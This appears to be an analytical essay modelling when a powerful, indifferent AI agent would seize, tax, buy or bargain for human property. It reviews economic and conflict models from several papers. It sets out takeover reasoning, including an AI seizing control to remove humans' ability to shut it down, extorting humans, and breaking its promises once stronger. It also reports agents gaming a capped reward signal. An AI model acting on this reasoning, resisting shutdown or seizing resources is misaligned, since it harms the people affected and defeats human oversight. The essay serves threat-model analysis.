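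When AI agents leave resources unused, they are not necessarily showing restraint. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of AI agents sent jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, nine jobs remained, and the servers could complete six and two of them. After learning that the larger server was working again, all the agents running on one model chose it, so the group finished six jobs instead of eight. The smaller server went unused because the agents crowded onto the larger one, even though each was trying to get its job done.

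Developers could try to make agents content by capping their reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), simple agents received a signal that their needs were met, and the reward from that signal was firmly capped. They learned to trigger the signal instead of completing the task, which would have earned more. Agents like these would not threaten a neighbour's land, but they would be useless to their owners, who would replace them much as Yudkowsky predicts for the AI in the woods. The agents went back to work once triggering the signal carried a modest penalty, so agents with a capped reward can still do useful work, at least in a toy problem.

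## When seizure pays: the basic calculation

The vending-machine agents kept a few dollars because nothing stopped them. An agent deciding whether to seize human land would face costs, and most people on both sides agree that it would weigh them against the gain. They disagree about how the costs would change as the agent grew richer. Suppose a single AI agent owns everything humans do not, cares nothing for people and wants more wealth.

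### The break-even condition

Let V be what human holdings are worth to the agent, p the chance that an attempt to seize them succeeds, and C the cost of seizure. Seizure pays if

pV > C

The cost includes the robots and energy the agent uses up, the damage it suffers, the cooperation it loses and any punishment that follows a failure. The risk of gaining nothing is already counted in p, the chance of success. If the holdings are worth 3,000 units to the agent and an attempt costs 2,000, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is greater than two in three. The condition applies to each holding separately, so an agent might gain from seizing a mine but not the town beside it.

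Neither the agent's wealth nor the human share appears in this condition. They can affect the decision only by changing V, p or C.

A rich agent would care less than a poor one about gaining another 3,000 units, but it would also care less about spending 2,000. An agent that ends up with 1,000 more units than it started with has gained, however little it values each unit. Wealth could even make it more willing to take the risk, since rich investors are usually more willing than poor ones to accept a gamble of a given size. The rich agent's indifference protects humans only if seizure has some downside for the agent besides lost wealth. If it slightly disliked harming people, for instance, that dislike could stay the same as it grew richer and valued extra units less.

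### The same holdings at two dates

If the cost of seizure is fixed at F, the condition is pV > F and the human share plays no part in it. If the cost is proportional, it is some fraction c of the agent's wealth W, and the condition becomes pV > cW, or

V/W > c/p

When one agent owns everything else, V/W is nearly equal to the human share. If that share is small enough, seizure is a bad deal, as Barnett argues.

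The following example compares the two kinds of cost, assuming that success is certain and that human holdings are worth as much to the agent as to their owners.

| | Date 1 | Date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All wealth | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Human holdings | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Human share | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Agent's gain if seizure costs 2,000 | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Agent's gain if seizure costs 0.05% of all wealth | +500 | −2,000 |

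With the fixed cost, seizure pays only at date 2. The human share has fallen by more than two thirds by then, but human holdings have grown in absolute value while the cost has stayed the same. With the proportional cost, seizure pays only at date 1, because the cost rises from 500 to 5,000 while human holdings only triple.

A shrinking human share helps protect human holdings as long as the cost of seizing them grows faster than they do, even if it grows more slowly than total wealth. Between the two dates, a cost that rose with the square root of total wealth would grow by a factor of about 3.2, just enough to outpace human holdings. In the earlier forty-year example, where human wealth grew 5 percent a year, any cost that grew by more than 5 percent a year would eventually exceed the value of what could be seized.

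Even if seizure eventually becomes unprofitable, an agent may act before then. Suppose total wealth is 1 million units at date 1 and human holdings are 1,000. From each date to the next, total wealth grows tenfold and human holdings grow threefold. Seizure costs 2,000 units plus 0.005 percent of total wealth. At date 1 the agent would spend 2,050 to gain 1,000, so it leaves humans alone. At date 2 it would spend 2,500 to gain 3,000, and at date 3 it would spend 7,000 to gain 9,000. By date 4 seizure would cost 52,000 and gain only 27,000, but the agent could already have taken everything at one of the two earlier dates. Humans are therefore safe only if seizure is unprofitable at every date.

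### Which costs grow with the agent's wealth

The amount of force and planning a seizure requires seems mostly fixed. The number of robots needed to occupy a valley depends on the valley and its defenders, and hardly at all on how many other robots the agent owns. Better technology would probably reduce the resources needed.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) bases a model on this kind of cost. He ranks people from weakest to strongest and lets an AI take everything from anyone weaker than itself. If the AI needs no resources to be strong and is stronger than every human, it takes everything, provided that it still has some use for the last unit. Gans then assumes that gaining strength uses resources, and that each further step uses at least as much as the one before. The AI keeps going as long as the next person's holdings are worth more than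 the extra resources needed to overpower that person. If this is true for everyone in the ranking, the AI again takes everything.

The AI's own wealth does not affect that comparison, because Gans assumes that the cost of strength depends only on how strong the AI becomes. His model shows what follows from this assumption, but it gives no evidence that the assumption holds in reality.

A fixed cost can protect a small owner without protecting humans as a group. Suppose 1,000 families own farms worth 3 units each, and clearing a farm costs 5. The agent would not seize the farms one by one. But if it could spend 2,000 on changing the law to make them all its property, it would get farms worth 3,000.

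The damage that humans could do is harder to classify. In their interview, Filan and Assadi had not settled whether richer AIs would have more to lose when they returned to the subject through the example of a data centre full of weaker AIs that knew stronger ones were about to take it. Assadi said that the weaker AIs might blow it up and leave nothing to steal, because a computer is much easier to break than land is to ruin. Filan expected owners to invest more in protection as computers became more valuable. Assadi thought the history of computing suggested the opposite, since early computers were kept in locked rooms and he has dropped his own many times. Filan answered that Assadi's computer was relatively unimportant, and they left the question open.

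Assadi's observation about cheap computers also supports the other side of the argument, since a machine cheap enough to leave unguarded is also cheap to lose. Suppose humans could wreck ten data centres before the agent stopped them. If the agent had grown richer by expanding from 1,000 centres to 10,000 similar ones, it would lose ten whether the attack came before or after the expansion, so the damage would be the same. If it still owned 1,000 but each had become ten times as valuable, the damage would have grown tenfold, in proportion to its wealth. Richer AIs therefore have more to lose from a human attack mainly if they keep their wealth in a few places that are hard to replace.

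A small risk of losing everything is clearly a proportional cost. Let q be the chance that the attempt ruins the agent, perhaps because humans still control a powerful weapon or because the fighting gets out of hand. Otherwise it succeeds and costs nothing. Seizure then pays if (1 − q)V > qW, which is the same as

q < V/(V + W)

The right-hand side is human holdings divided by all wealth, so the largest risk of ruin the agent would accept equals the human share of wealth. That risk is one in 1,000 at date 1 and about one in 3,300 at date 2.

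This is probably the best argument that a small share protects humans. It works even if humans could not win a war, but only if the agent's risk of ruin lasts. Between the two dates, the risk the agent would accept falls by a factor of about 3.3. If better security cut the actual risk by more than that, the agent would be more willing to attack at date 2 than at date 1. A patient agent could also spend years making itself harder to ruin before attacking.

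Gans describes a risk of ruin that comes from another AI rather than from humans. He assumes that an AI can become stronger only by building another AI that specialises in gaining power. The first AI would then face the same problem that humans face with AI, since the stronger machine might take everything its maker owned. He concludes that the first AI would choose not to build it. This conclusion is weaker for an agent that already owned most of the world's robots and computers, because it might be able to overpower people without building a stronger AI.

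The loss from reduced cooperation could also grow with the economy. Assadi cites Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A loss proportional to the whole economy, like this one, would easily outweigh a gain of 0.03 percent. But the Bolsheviks took nearly everything, and taking the last 0.03 percent would do similar harm only if other owners then expected to lose their property too. If one agent owned everything else, there would be no other owners to worry, so the size of the loss depends on how many agents there are.

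### Fear of humans as a reason to attack

If humans could ruin the agent when it attacked them, they might also be able to ruin it when it left them alone. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies an AI with this worry. The AI earns a reward r at each step, and humans may shut it down for good at any step with probability h. Its discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much it values the next step's reward against today's. It can end the danger by seizing control, which costs C and one step's reward. Doing so pays if

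C < r × [γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))]

The first term in the brackets is the value of a future without shutdowns, starting from the next step. The second is the value of continuing under human control.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step, the AI would give up as much as about 49 steps' reward to remove that risk. That is nearly half the value of a future with no risk of shutdown, which would be worth 100 steps' reward to it. With γ at 0.9, it would give up less than 4 steps' reward, even if the chance of shutdown were 10 percent.

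This formula does not include what humans own. The AI gains safety, and the amount it would give up for that safety is a multiple of r, so the gain grows as the AI becomes richer. The ability to hurt a rich agent therefore increases both what the agent would lose from seizure and what it would gain. Saklakov adds that humans who expected an attack would have reason to shut the AI down first, so peace would be unstable whenever the AI stood to gain from fighting.

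Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which leaves out the risk that the attempt ruins the AI. The result also weakens quickly as humans become less dangerous. With γ at 0.99, once the chance of shutdown at each step falls below about one in 10,000, the AI would not attack even if C were zero, because giving up one step's reward would lose it more than it would gain by removing the shutdown risk. Humans who owned 0.03 percent of all wealth and no longer controlled any government might well be that harmless. In that case the AI's decision would again depend on what their holdings were worth.

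### Contests with a much poorer defender

So far the chance of success and the cost have been fixed numbers. In a real struggle both depend on how much each side spends. The economists Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, write the attacker's chance of winning as

p = ψA^m / (ψA^m + (1 − ψ)D^m)

where A is the attacker's spending and D the defender's. The number ψ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the attacker's technical advantage, with ½ meaning that neither side has one. The number m measures how decisive spending is. If neither side has an advantage and the attacker spends ten times as much, it wins 76 percent of the time when m is ½, 91 percent when m is 1 and 99.9 percent when m is 3.

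Suppose the agent attacks the human holdings of 3,000 at date 2, with m equal to 1 and no advantage on either side. If humans spent 30 on defence, the agent would do best by spending 270. It would win 90 percent of the time and gain 2,430 on average after paying for the attack. If humans spent 750, the agent would do best by spending 750 as well, and its average gain would be 750. In general, its best attack brings in

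(√V − √D)²

so attacking pays unless humans spend as much on defence as their holdings are worth. The agent's fortune is missing from this formula too. Once another unit of weapons adds less than one unit to the expected prize, the agent stops buying weapons, however many it could afford.

This helps a poor defender, because a rich attacker has no reason to use more than a small fraction of its wealth. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) argues more generally that poorer contenders have good reason to put a larger share of what they own into fighting, and that they often improve their position relative to richer ones, who gain ground only when conflict is decisive enough. The paper uses this idea to explain why democracies and other political systems often redistribute income from rich to poor.

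The paradox of power may not extend to humans facing an AI economy. In Cruz and Torrens's model (*The paradox of power revisited*, 2019), it holds for conflict within a group but fails for conflict between groups. Humans arguing about taxes in a state they shared with AI agents might resemble the first case, while two separate economies competing for land would look more like the second.

Fighting is expensive for humans even when the two sides are evenly matched. In the example where both sides spend 750, neither could do better by changing its spending alone. Humans have an even chance of keeping 3,000, so after spending 750 they end up with 750 on average. Both sides would prefer a deal in which humans handed over 1,500 and nobody bought weapons. Although this would be extortion, it would leave humans with twice as much, on average, as fighting would.

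The result is much worse for humans if the agent's weapons are better. Suppose ψ is 0.99, so each unit the agent spends has as much effect as 99 units of human spending. When both sides choose their best spending, each spends about 30, and the agent wins 99 percent of the time. Humans could afford to spend far more, but it would barely improve their chances. A technical advantage can therefore make the agent almost certain to win, which greater wealth does not do by itself, although great wealth can pay for better technology.

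Hirshleifer had earlier objected that a formula based on the ratio of spending treats a side that gives up too harshly. If D is zero, even the smallest attack takes everything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed using the difference in spending instead:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(D − A)))

where k measures how quickly a lead in spending turns into victory. A defender who spends nothing now keeps something, because the winner gets tired, lacks information and has to find and extract the spoils. In his example the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side spends about 66 and takes 93 percent. The other side spends nothing and keeps 7 percent, which is better for it than fighting. Humans who surrendered might keep less, since land and sunlight are easy to find.

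Under Hirshleifer's formula, a small prize can also prevent conflict. If the prize is worth no more than 4/k to either side, where k measures how quickly spending turns into victory, neither side gains by buying the first weapon. With k at 0.04, the limit is 100. The limit does not depend on how wealthy the two sides are. When neither side arms, they split the prize equally, so the result fits a disputed resource better than land that humans already occupy. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that a contest of this kind has only one equilibrium, which is one of four types: peace, submission, insurgency or war.

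Defence may also work differently from attack. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate fortifications from offensive weapons and examine when property can be fully secure because nobody finds it worthwhile to make offensive weapons at all. The first contest formula shows how this could protect a very poor owner. Suppose m is 1 and humans build their defences before the agent decides whether to attack. The agent then does best to spend nothing if

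D ≥ V × ψ/(1 − ψ)

Humans can protect holdings of 3,000 by spending 300 if defence is ten times as effective as attack, even against an agent that owns the rest of the world. If attack is ten times as effective as defence, they would need to spend 30,000, ten times everything they own.

These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody can observe how effective future AI weapons will be against future defences, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, noted that, as far as they knew, nobody had estimated such formulas from real conflicts. They also warned against assuming that patience favours peace. War is destructive, so a settlement is usually better in the short run. But a victory can change the balance of power for a long time, so a side that cares a great deal about the future may prefer to fight now.

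The agent might use lawsuits or lobbying instead of war. Skaperdas and Vaidya apply the same kind of formula to these contests, in which the two sides pay for evidence and arguments, and add a number for what the judge or legislator believed beforehand. Suppose the judge starts out 90 percent sure that the owners are in the right, the evidence favours neither side, and m is 1. If the agent outspends the owners ten to one, it wins about 53 percent of the time, and at a hundred to one it wins 92 percent of the time. A tendency to side with existing owners can therefore make up for a large gap in spending. It helps less when the owners can afford almost nothing. A single ruling or statute can also transfer many holdings at once.

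### Ignoring, buying or going elsewhere

When pV exceeds C, seizing human holdings is better for the agent than ignoring them, but it also has to beat the agent's other options. The agent could buy the holdings at a price P and gain V − P, or get the same resources elsewhere at a cost N and gain V − N.

Suppose the holdings are worth 3,500 to the agent and an attempt to seize them costs 2,000. If the agent had no other way to get the resources, it would attack if its chance of success were above 57 percent. But if the owners would sell for 3,000 and the same resources cost 2,800 elsewhere, the agent can gain 700 peacefully by buying there, so it needs a chance above 77 percent.

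If humans own only a small share of wealth, buying them out looks cheap. At date 2 the agent could buy everything humans own for 3,000 units, or 0.03 percent of its wealth. If seizure cost 2,000 and carried a risk of ruin greater than about one in 10,000, buying would be better. But some owners might refuse to sell. The agent might also pay in its own shares or promises and later refuse to honour them, and cancelling a debt is likely to be much easier than clearing people out of a valley.

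The cost of getting resources elsewhere largely decides when an agent would want human land. An agent short of money or machines would begin with the cheapest source and move on as its needs grew, much as farmers take up the best soil first. The costs in this table are invented, for one unit of energy from solar panels:

| Where the panels go | Panels | Site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land the agent already owns | 1 | 0 | 1 |
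| Open sea | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Human farmland, after seizure | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Space | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The agent would fill its own land and then the sea, and it would take the farmland before putting anything in space. Owners could charge at most 4 for the site, because at a higher price the agent would go to space. If they asked for less than 3, the agent would buy the site rather than seize it.

Small changes in these costs can affect the order in which the agent takes sites. If cheaper rockets brought the cost of space down to 3.5, the agent would skip the farmland, and space has so much more sunlight that it might not return for a very long time. If better robots cut the cost of seizing the farmland from 3 to 1, the agent would take it before it tried the sea. Cheap access to space is therefore better protection than a small share, but it has to arrive before seizure becomes cheap. It also protects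 only the land and not its sunlight, which enough collectors in space would eventually block.

An agent may leave some resources alone because it has no way to use them. In Gans's model, a paperclip-making AI can spend resources on technology that lets it use a wider range of materials. It stops when spending one more unit of resources would bring in only one more unit, and that point may come before it can use everything. A machine that could work only with metal would ignore farmland until it was worth developing a way to use soil.

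The order assumes that the agent has time to develop its alternatives. An agent whose wealth grows 30 percent a year gains about 2.2 percent in a month. At date 2 that is roughly 220,000 units, more than 70 times the market value of everything humans own. If the agent could keep growing only by using human land while it built its factories in space, a month's delay would cost it far more than the land. It could pay the owners ten times the market price and still be much better off than if it waited. But if the owners held out for most of the 220,000, seizure would start to look cheaper than buying.

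Land that AI agents badly needed would normally be expensive, because they would bid up its price. If humans own a great deal of land but only a tiny share of total wealth, that suggests the agents have found cheap substitutes for it. It could also mean that buyers expect someone to seize the land and won't pay much for a title that may soon be worthless.

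## Models in which a stronger agent chooses between trading, taxing and stealing

Many holdings produce something every year, and how much they produce may depend on whether their owners keep working. An agent strong enough to take everything might therefore gain more by taking part of the output each year, or by paying for it. The basic calculation omits this possibility because it treats seizure as a single decision about a holding of fixed value.

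In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) models these choices for an AI that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson starts with a world in which governments can punish the AI, then removes human advantages one at a time: the power to punish, the chance to leave, and the AI's stake in what people will produce later. He concludes that the AI would take everything only if people could neither punish it nor leave, and it cared little about the future.

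### Punishing theft

As long as governments can still punish the AI, it gains most from stealing zinc without being punished, less from buying it, and least from stealing it and being punished. The punishment might be a fine, a limit on its electricity or computing power, or the loss of money it had deposited as a bond. If the AI expects punishment, it buys the zinc.

The AI expects punishment only if people would gain by carrying it out. Suppose they would have to spend 50 units to recover the zinc and penalise the AI. They would do so if they would otherwise lose 80 units, but not if they would lose only 30, so the AI can safely commit the smaller theft. Thompson accepts this result and compares it to the crimes that societies tolerate because perfect enforcement would be too expensive.

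A small holding is therefore in more danger than a large one. An AI could seize a thousand farms one by one if no single farm were worth the cost of a prosecution. Real courts punish small thefts partly to deter the next thief, but a game played only once leaves out this deterrence. In either case, the risk depends on the size of the loss compared with the cost of enforcing the law, and the human share of all wealth has no direct effect.

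Punishment also works only on an AI with something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that today's law lets a company delete its AI whenever it likes, so an AI that expects deletion has no reason to fear a fine. They argue that courts could deter AIs that owned property and could make contracts. AI agents that owned nearly everything would have plenty to lose, but it is doubtful that governments run by people with 0.03 percent of all wealth could still enforce penalties against them.

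### Taking part of the output every year

Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish. Even so, stealing everything today would leave the AI less to steal later. If equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas, people who have lost everything can move some of their mining to a rival that takes less. If there is no rival, or the rivals collude, people have little reason to dig more zinc than they need.

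Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything in one period, and T what it gets each period by taking only part, which he calls taxing. Let s be what it can still steal in each later period after stealing everything once. He assumes that S > T > s, and that buying zinc brings the AI less than any of these, so it never buys.

With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Stealing brings in S now and s in every later period, which is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

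T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI gets today by stealing, and the left-hand side is the discounted loss in the next period. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the condition is 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least two thirds. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 to the AI and stealing 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110.

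This gives the AI an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in people's future output that makes it better off taking only part of what they produce. Thompson borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

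An AI that expects to live a long time can still have a low discount factor. If it can earn 30 percent a year on its investments, a unit today is worth as much to it as 1.30 units next year, so its discount factor for yearly income is at most 1/1.30, or about 0.77. If human output grew by 5 percent a year, the tax would grow too, and the effective factor would be 1.05/1.30, or about 0.81. That is still above two thirds, so the AI would tax. But if it could earn more than about 58 percent a year, it would do better to steal everything and invest the proceeds. In an economy that doubled every month, as Hanson imagines, it would steal immediately. The gap in growth rates that shrinks the human share also makes future taxes on humans less valuable to the AI.

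The size of human holdings cancels out of Thompson's condition, and the human share doesn't appear in it. If S, T and s were all a thousand times larger, the AI would still tax at a discount factor of two thirds or more. The condition depends on how much of the output would disappear if people lost everything.

An encompassing interest also gives an AI more reason to protect people's output than their ownership. Thompson says his reasoning applies equally to an AI that enslaves people, and that such an AI would give them food, healthcare and education as long as these raised their output. These people would own nothing, but the AI would have the same reason not to ruin them. He suggests that an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. But nobody could hold a monopolist to that promise, and the limit would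 last only as long as the extra output was worth more to the AI than breaking it.

### Owners whose work adds nothing

The same condition can be written as

S − T ≤ δ(S − s)

If S is a whole period's output, the left-hand side is what people keep after the tax. S − s is the output that would disappear in each later period if people lost everything. The AI therefore lets people keep no more than the discounted value of what they add to later output.

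Rentiers add nothing to output, because the land yields as much without them. If a field produces 100 units a year whoever owns it, the AI can seize it and take 100 units every year. Any tax that leaves the owners an income raises less. For rentiers in general, s would be at least as large as T, so no discount factor below 1 would make taxing the better choice. The table shows how much more patient the AI must be to prefer taxing as owners become less necessary, with S at 100 and T at 40.

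| Output left each period after a seizure (s) | Discount factor needed for the AI to tax |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 1, which no AI reaches |
| 60 | None is high enough |

In the last row, patience makes matters worse for the owners. By seizing instead of taxing, the AI gains 60 units at once and another 20 in every later period. Seizing is therefore worth 80 units more than taxing at a discount factor of 0.5, 240 more at 0.9, and 2,040 more at 0.99. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, which would help people whose work it needs but hurt people who only own things.

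Owners might still add a little to their land's yield, perhaps because they know the ground or keep the drains clear. Suppose the land would yield 95 without them and 100 with them. A very patient AI would then prefer taxing the owners to seizing the land, but only if the tax took about 95 percent of the yield. If the yield had grown enormously, the remaining 5 percent could still be a comfortable income.

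Damage from the seizure could also deter the AI, but a single episode of damage would have to be severe, because the AI now compares it with the extra rent from every future year. If the AI seizes the field that yields 100 a year instead of collecting a tax of 40, it gains 60 more every year, which is worth 600 in total at a discount factor of 0.9 and 6,000 at 0.99. To deter the AI, the fighting would have to destroy six years of output in the first case and sixty in the second.

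Landowners could not save their property by leaving either, because they can't take their land to a rival's territory. Factories are also hard to move, and a company's shares are worth little if the local AI has taken its factories. In Thompson's model, a rival gains from newcomers because they bring their ability to produce zinc, but refugees who had lived off land they no longer held would bring it nothing to tax.

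Thompson argues in a footnote that people would remain worth taxing because of comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc, but its processing power would be more valuable for designing spacecraft or tiny machines. It would therefore leave the mining to people and tax their work.

The footnote assumes that the alternative to a human miner is the superintelligence's own attention. But the superintelligence could build simple machines with only as much intelligence as mining requires. People also occupy land, which can be worth more than trade with them, as in Yudkowsky's example of the two countries. Suppose a plot feeds a miner who digs 10 kilograms of zinc a day, of which the AI takes 4. If solar panels on the same plot could power machines that dig 50 kilograms a day, the AI would lose 46 kilograms a day by leaving the miner there.

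All the people in Gans's model are rentiers in this sense, because the AI can use their resources without them. His AI cannot tax or trade, and it gets a single sum from each person it overpowers. How many people it takes from depends on the absolute size of their holdings. Suppose ten people each own 3.5 units, and overpowering the weakest takes 1 unit of the AI's resources, the next weakest another 2, and so on up to 10 for the strongest. The AI takes from three people and stops, because overpowering the fourth would take 4 units and gain it only 3.5. If everyone's holdings triple to 10.5 units and the resources needed to overpower them stay the same, it takes from all ten, even if the human share of total wealth has fallen.

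Gans adds that an AI starting with no resources would have to rob the weakest people first and use what it took to become strong enough to rob stronger ones. It could not continue if its early victims owned too little for this. An AI that already owned most of the world's wealth would not have this limit.

### Paying before the goods exist

In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one opportunity to take anything, perhaps because many strong AIs compete for the same people and none can count on keeping them. Since the AI has no future gains to protect, it has no reason to tax people instead of stealing from them, and if they have dug a lot of zinc, it will steal it all.

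People can avoid having their zinc stolen by digging only enough for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has dug up, so if it wants more it has to pay in advance. It pays if the discounted value of the zinc it would receive later is greater than what it would get by ignoring people and looking elsewhere. For example, if the zinc is worth 50 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 30, the AI pays if its discount factor over the waiting period is above 0.6. People then deliver as promised, because they would lose more if the AI came to collect the debt. Thompson adapts this argument from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

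The argument assumes that ignoring people who own very little is better for the AI than stealing from them. Thompson argues that if people have only a little zinc, the AI can make better use of the energy, computing power and attention that stealing it would take. Of all the steps in his model, this comes closest to the claim that small holdings are not worth taking. It concerns absolute value, since people are protected by having little zinc to steal, however rich the AI is. Like a similar step in Barnett's argument, it fails if the AI needs few resources to build enough machines to steal and do everything else as well.

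Rentiers can't use this strategy, because if they stopped farming, the soil, the minerals and the sunlight would still be there for the AI to take. The AI could get the game's large prize whatever the owners decided, so it would always steal.

The game also ends once people have delivered the zinc, so the AI cannot take back what it paid. Outside the model, people would be safer if the AI paid them in food, medicine or services they could use straight away, because it could later seize machines or company shares.

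Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal but might harm them by accident, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they can't pay more than they have, so here a small share of wealth makes them less secure. If humans owned 3,000 of 10 million units of wealth, and a cleaner process cost the AI 10,000 units, or 0.1 percent of all wealth, it would refuse any offer they could make.

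### Bargaining over a shared pot

Thompson's AI is so strong that resistance is hopeless. If people can still fight back, both sides have to consider what a war would destroy. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a model from the study of international relations. Two sides share a pot of resources worth 1. A war destroys a fraction d of it, and the winner gets the rest. If the AI would win with probability p and already holds a share q, it gains by fighting only if

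p(1 − d) > q

If a war would destroy 20 percent of the pot and the AI has an even chance of winning the rest, war is worth 0.4 of the pot to the AI, so it fights only if it holds less than that. As Barnett argues, some settlement would leave both sides better off than a war.

In this model, humans' small share protects them a great deal. If humans own 0.03 percent of the pot, the AI holds 99.97 percent. Even if it were certain to win a war, it would end up with less by fighting if the war destroyed more than 0.03 percent of the pot. An AI that held half the pot and was certain to win would fight even if the war destroyed 49 percent of it.

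The protection comes from treating the damage of war as a proportional cost, a fraction of everything the two sides own. If war damaged only the property they were fighting over, an AI that was certain to win would gain whatever survived. Goldstein limits his argument to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to that of humans. He says that the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power grows, and that strategic models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. Humans who own 0.03 percent of everything may well be outside that range, unless their share of weapons is much larger than their share of wealth.

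If humans have kept such weapons, their small share creates a different danger because they have little to lose. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the pot. Counting only wealth, humans with a 0.03 percent share would gain on average by attacking if their chance of winning was better than about one in 2,700. Few people would risk their lives on those odds, but an AI could not be sure that humans wouldn't. If humans had a 1 percent chance of winning, the settlement in this model would give them between 0.8 and 20.8 percent of the pot. A tiny human share is therefore stable in this model only if humans also have very little power.

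Wars still happen, in this account, when the two sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose again that a war would destroy 20 percent of the pot. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 90 percent, it will demand at least 72 percent of the pot. If humans put their own chance at 50 percent, they will demand at least 40 percent. These demands add up to 112 percent of the pot, so no deal can satisfy both sides. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because tests measure AI capabilities poorly, there is no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that they could lose.

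As the human share shrinks, so does the risk of defeat that an AI can accept to seize it, so mistakes about small probabilities matter more. If an AI with 99.97 percent of everything estimated that risk at one in 10,000 when it was really one in 1,000, it would start a war it should have avoided.

A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose there is a pot worth 1 in each of eleven years, and a war would destroy 20 percent of that year's pot and every later one, with the winner taking the rest. Humans have an even chance of winning now but only a 10 percent chance from the second year on. Fighting now is worth 4.4 to them. If they wait, they might get the whole of the first year's pot. But the AI could then get 7.2 by fighting for the remaining ten, so it would never leave them more than 2.8. Waiting is therefore worth at most 3.8, so humans do better by fighting immediately.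 The AI would promise them more to avoid this, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

This reason for war is most dangerous while humans are still strong enough to win, which probably means before their share has become negligible. Goldstein suggests slowing the growth of AI capabilities to reduce the danger. He adds that some concessions themselves shift power. An AI would be weaker in the next negotiation if it agreed to keep its off-switch, and stronger if it persuaded humans to remove it. Giving up a region full of power stations could also shift power to the AI, so humans would have reason to refuse even if the region were a small part of what they owned.

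He also worries that a limited conflict would be hard to keep limited. Human enemies often stop at a coastline or a border, or spare each other's cities, because each side has something similar to protect. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so they could gain nothing from a rule that spared cities and civilians. He suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. Human holdings scattered among AI-owned land would make it much harder to find an obvious place to stop.

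### Trading until war looks wasteful

Salib and Goldstein model people and AIs as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can either attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had ignored each other.

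A law against deleting AIs would not reliably solve the problem. In one version, people exploit AIs but treat them well enough that the AIs get 1,500 and people get 3,500, so the AIs do better by obeying than by rebelling. But if a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, people cannot give the AIs enough to prevent a rebellion and still gain from exploiting them.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the agreement. In their example, each trade leaves both sides with 3 units instead of 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 2,000 more than it would in peace, so a side that can expect more than 1,000 trades does better to keep trading, provided it values later trades as much as earlier ones. An attack can win only "the limited value that exists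 today", while trade can go on indefinitely.

Human holdings are part of the prize in this game, and the original numbers give both sides equal wealth. Suppose people own 3 units and the AIs own 5,997. In the original game, a lone attack destroys 1,000 of the 6,000 units. If it still did, the AIs would end up with 5,000 and lose 997 by attacking. If people with so little could do only 1 unit of damage, the AIs would end up with 5,999 and gain 2. A small share again helps people only if the damage stays large as they become poorer.

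The comparison between a single seizure and endless trade also fails for land, because seized land keeps producing. Suppose an AI rents a field for 2 units a year and makes 5 from it, so the contract brings it 3 a year. If it seizes the field, it makes all 5 every year. It loses nothing when the contract ends, because the owner contributed only the field. Repeated trade makes peace more attractive when the other side keeps creating something new. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to stay useful for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage, so their argument is stronger for workers than for people who live on income from property.

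They limit their model to AIs of moderate power, which they define loosely as roughly human level with a wide margin on both sides. A much stronger AI might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They think a system could be far more capable than any human without reaching that point, but the point might come sooner for people who lived only from property than for workers.

### Patience when humans can switch the AI off

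Saklakov's AI would give up part of its income to remove the risk of a shutdown. If seizing control costs it nothing beyond the reward for one step, it does so when its discount factor is greater than

1/(1 + √h)

where h is the chance that humans shut it down at each step. If h is 1 percent, the limit is about 0.91. If h is one in a million, it is about 0.999. What humans own matters here only if it affects h. People with a tiny share of all wealth might still own the power station that the AI runs on, and it could remove that danger by buying the station.

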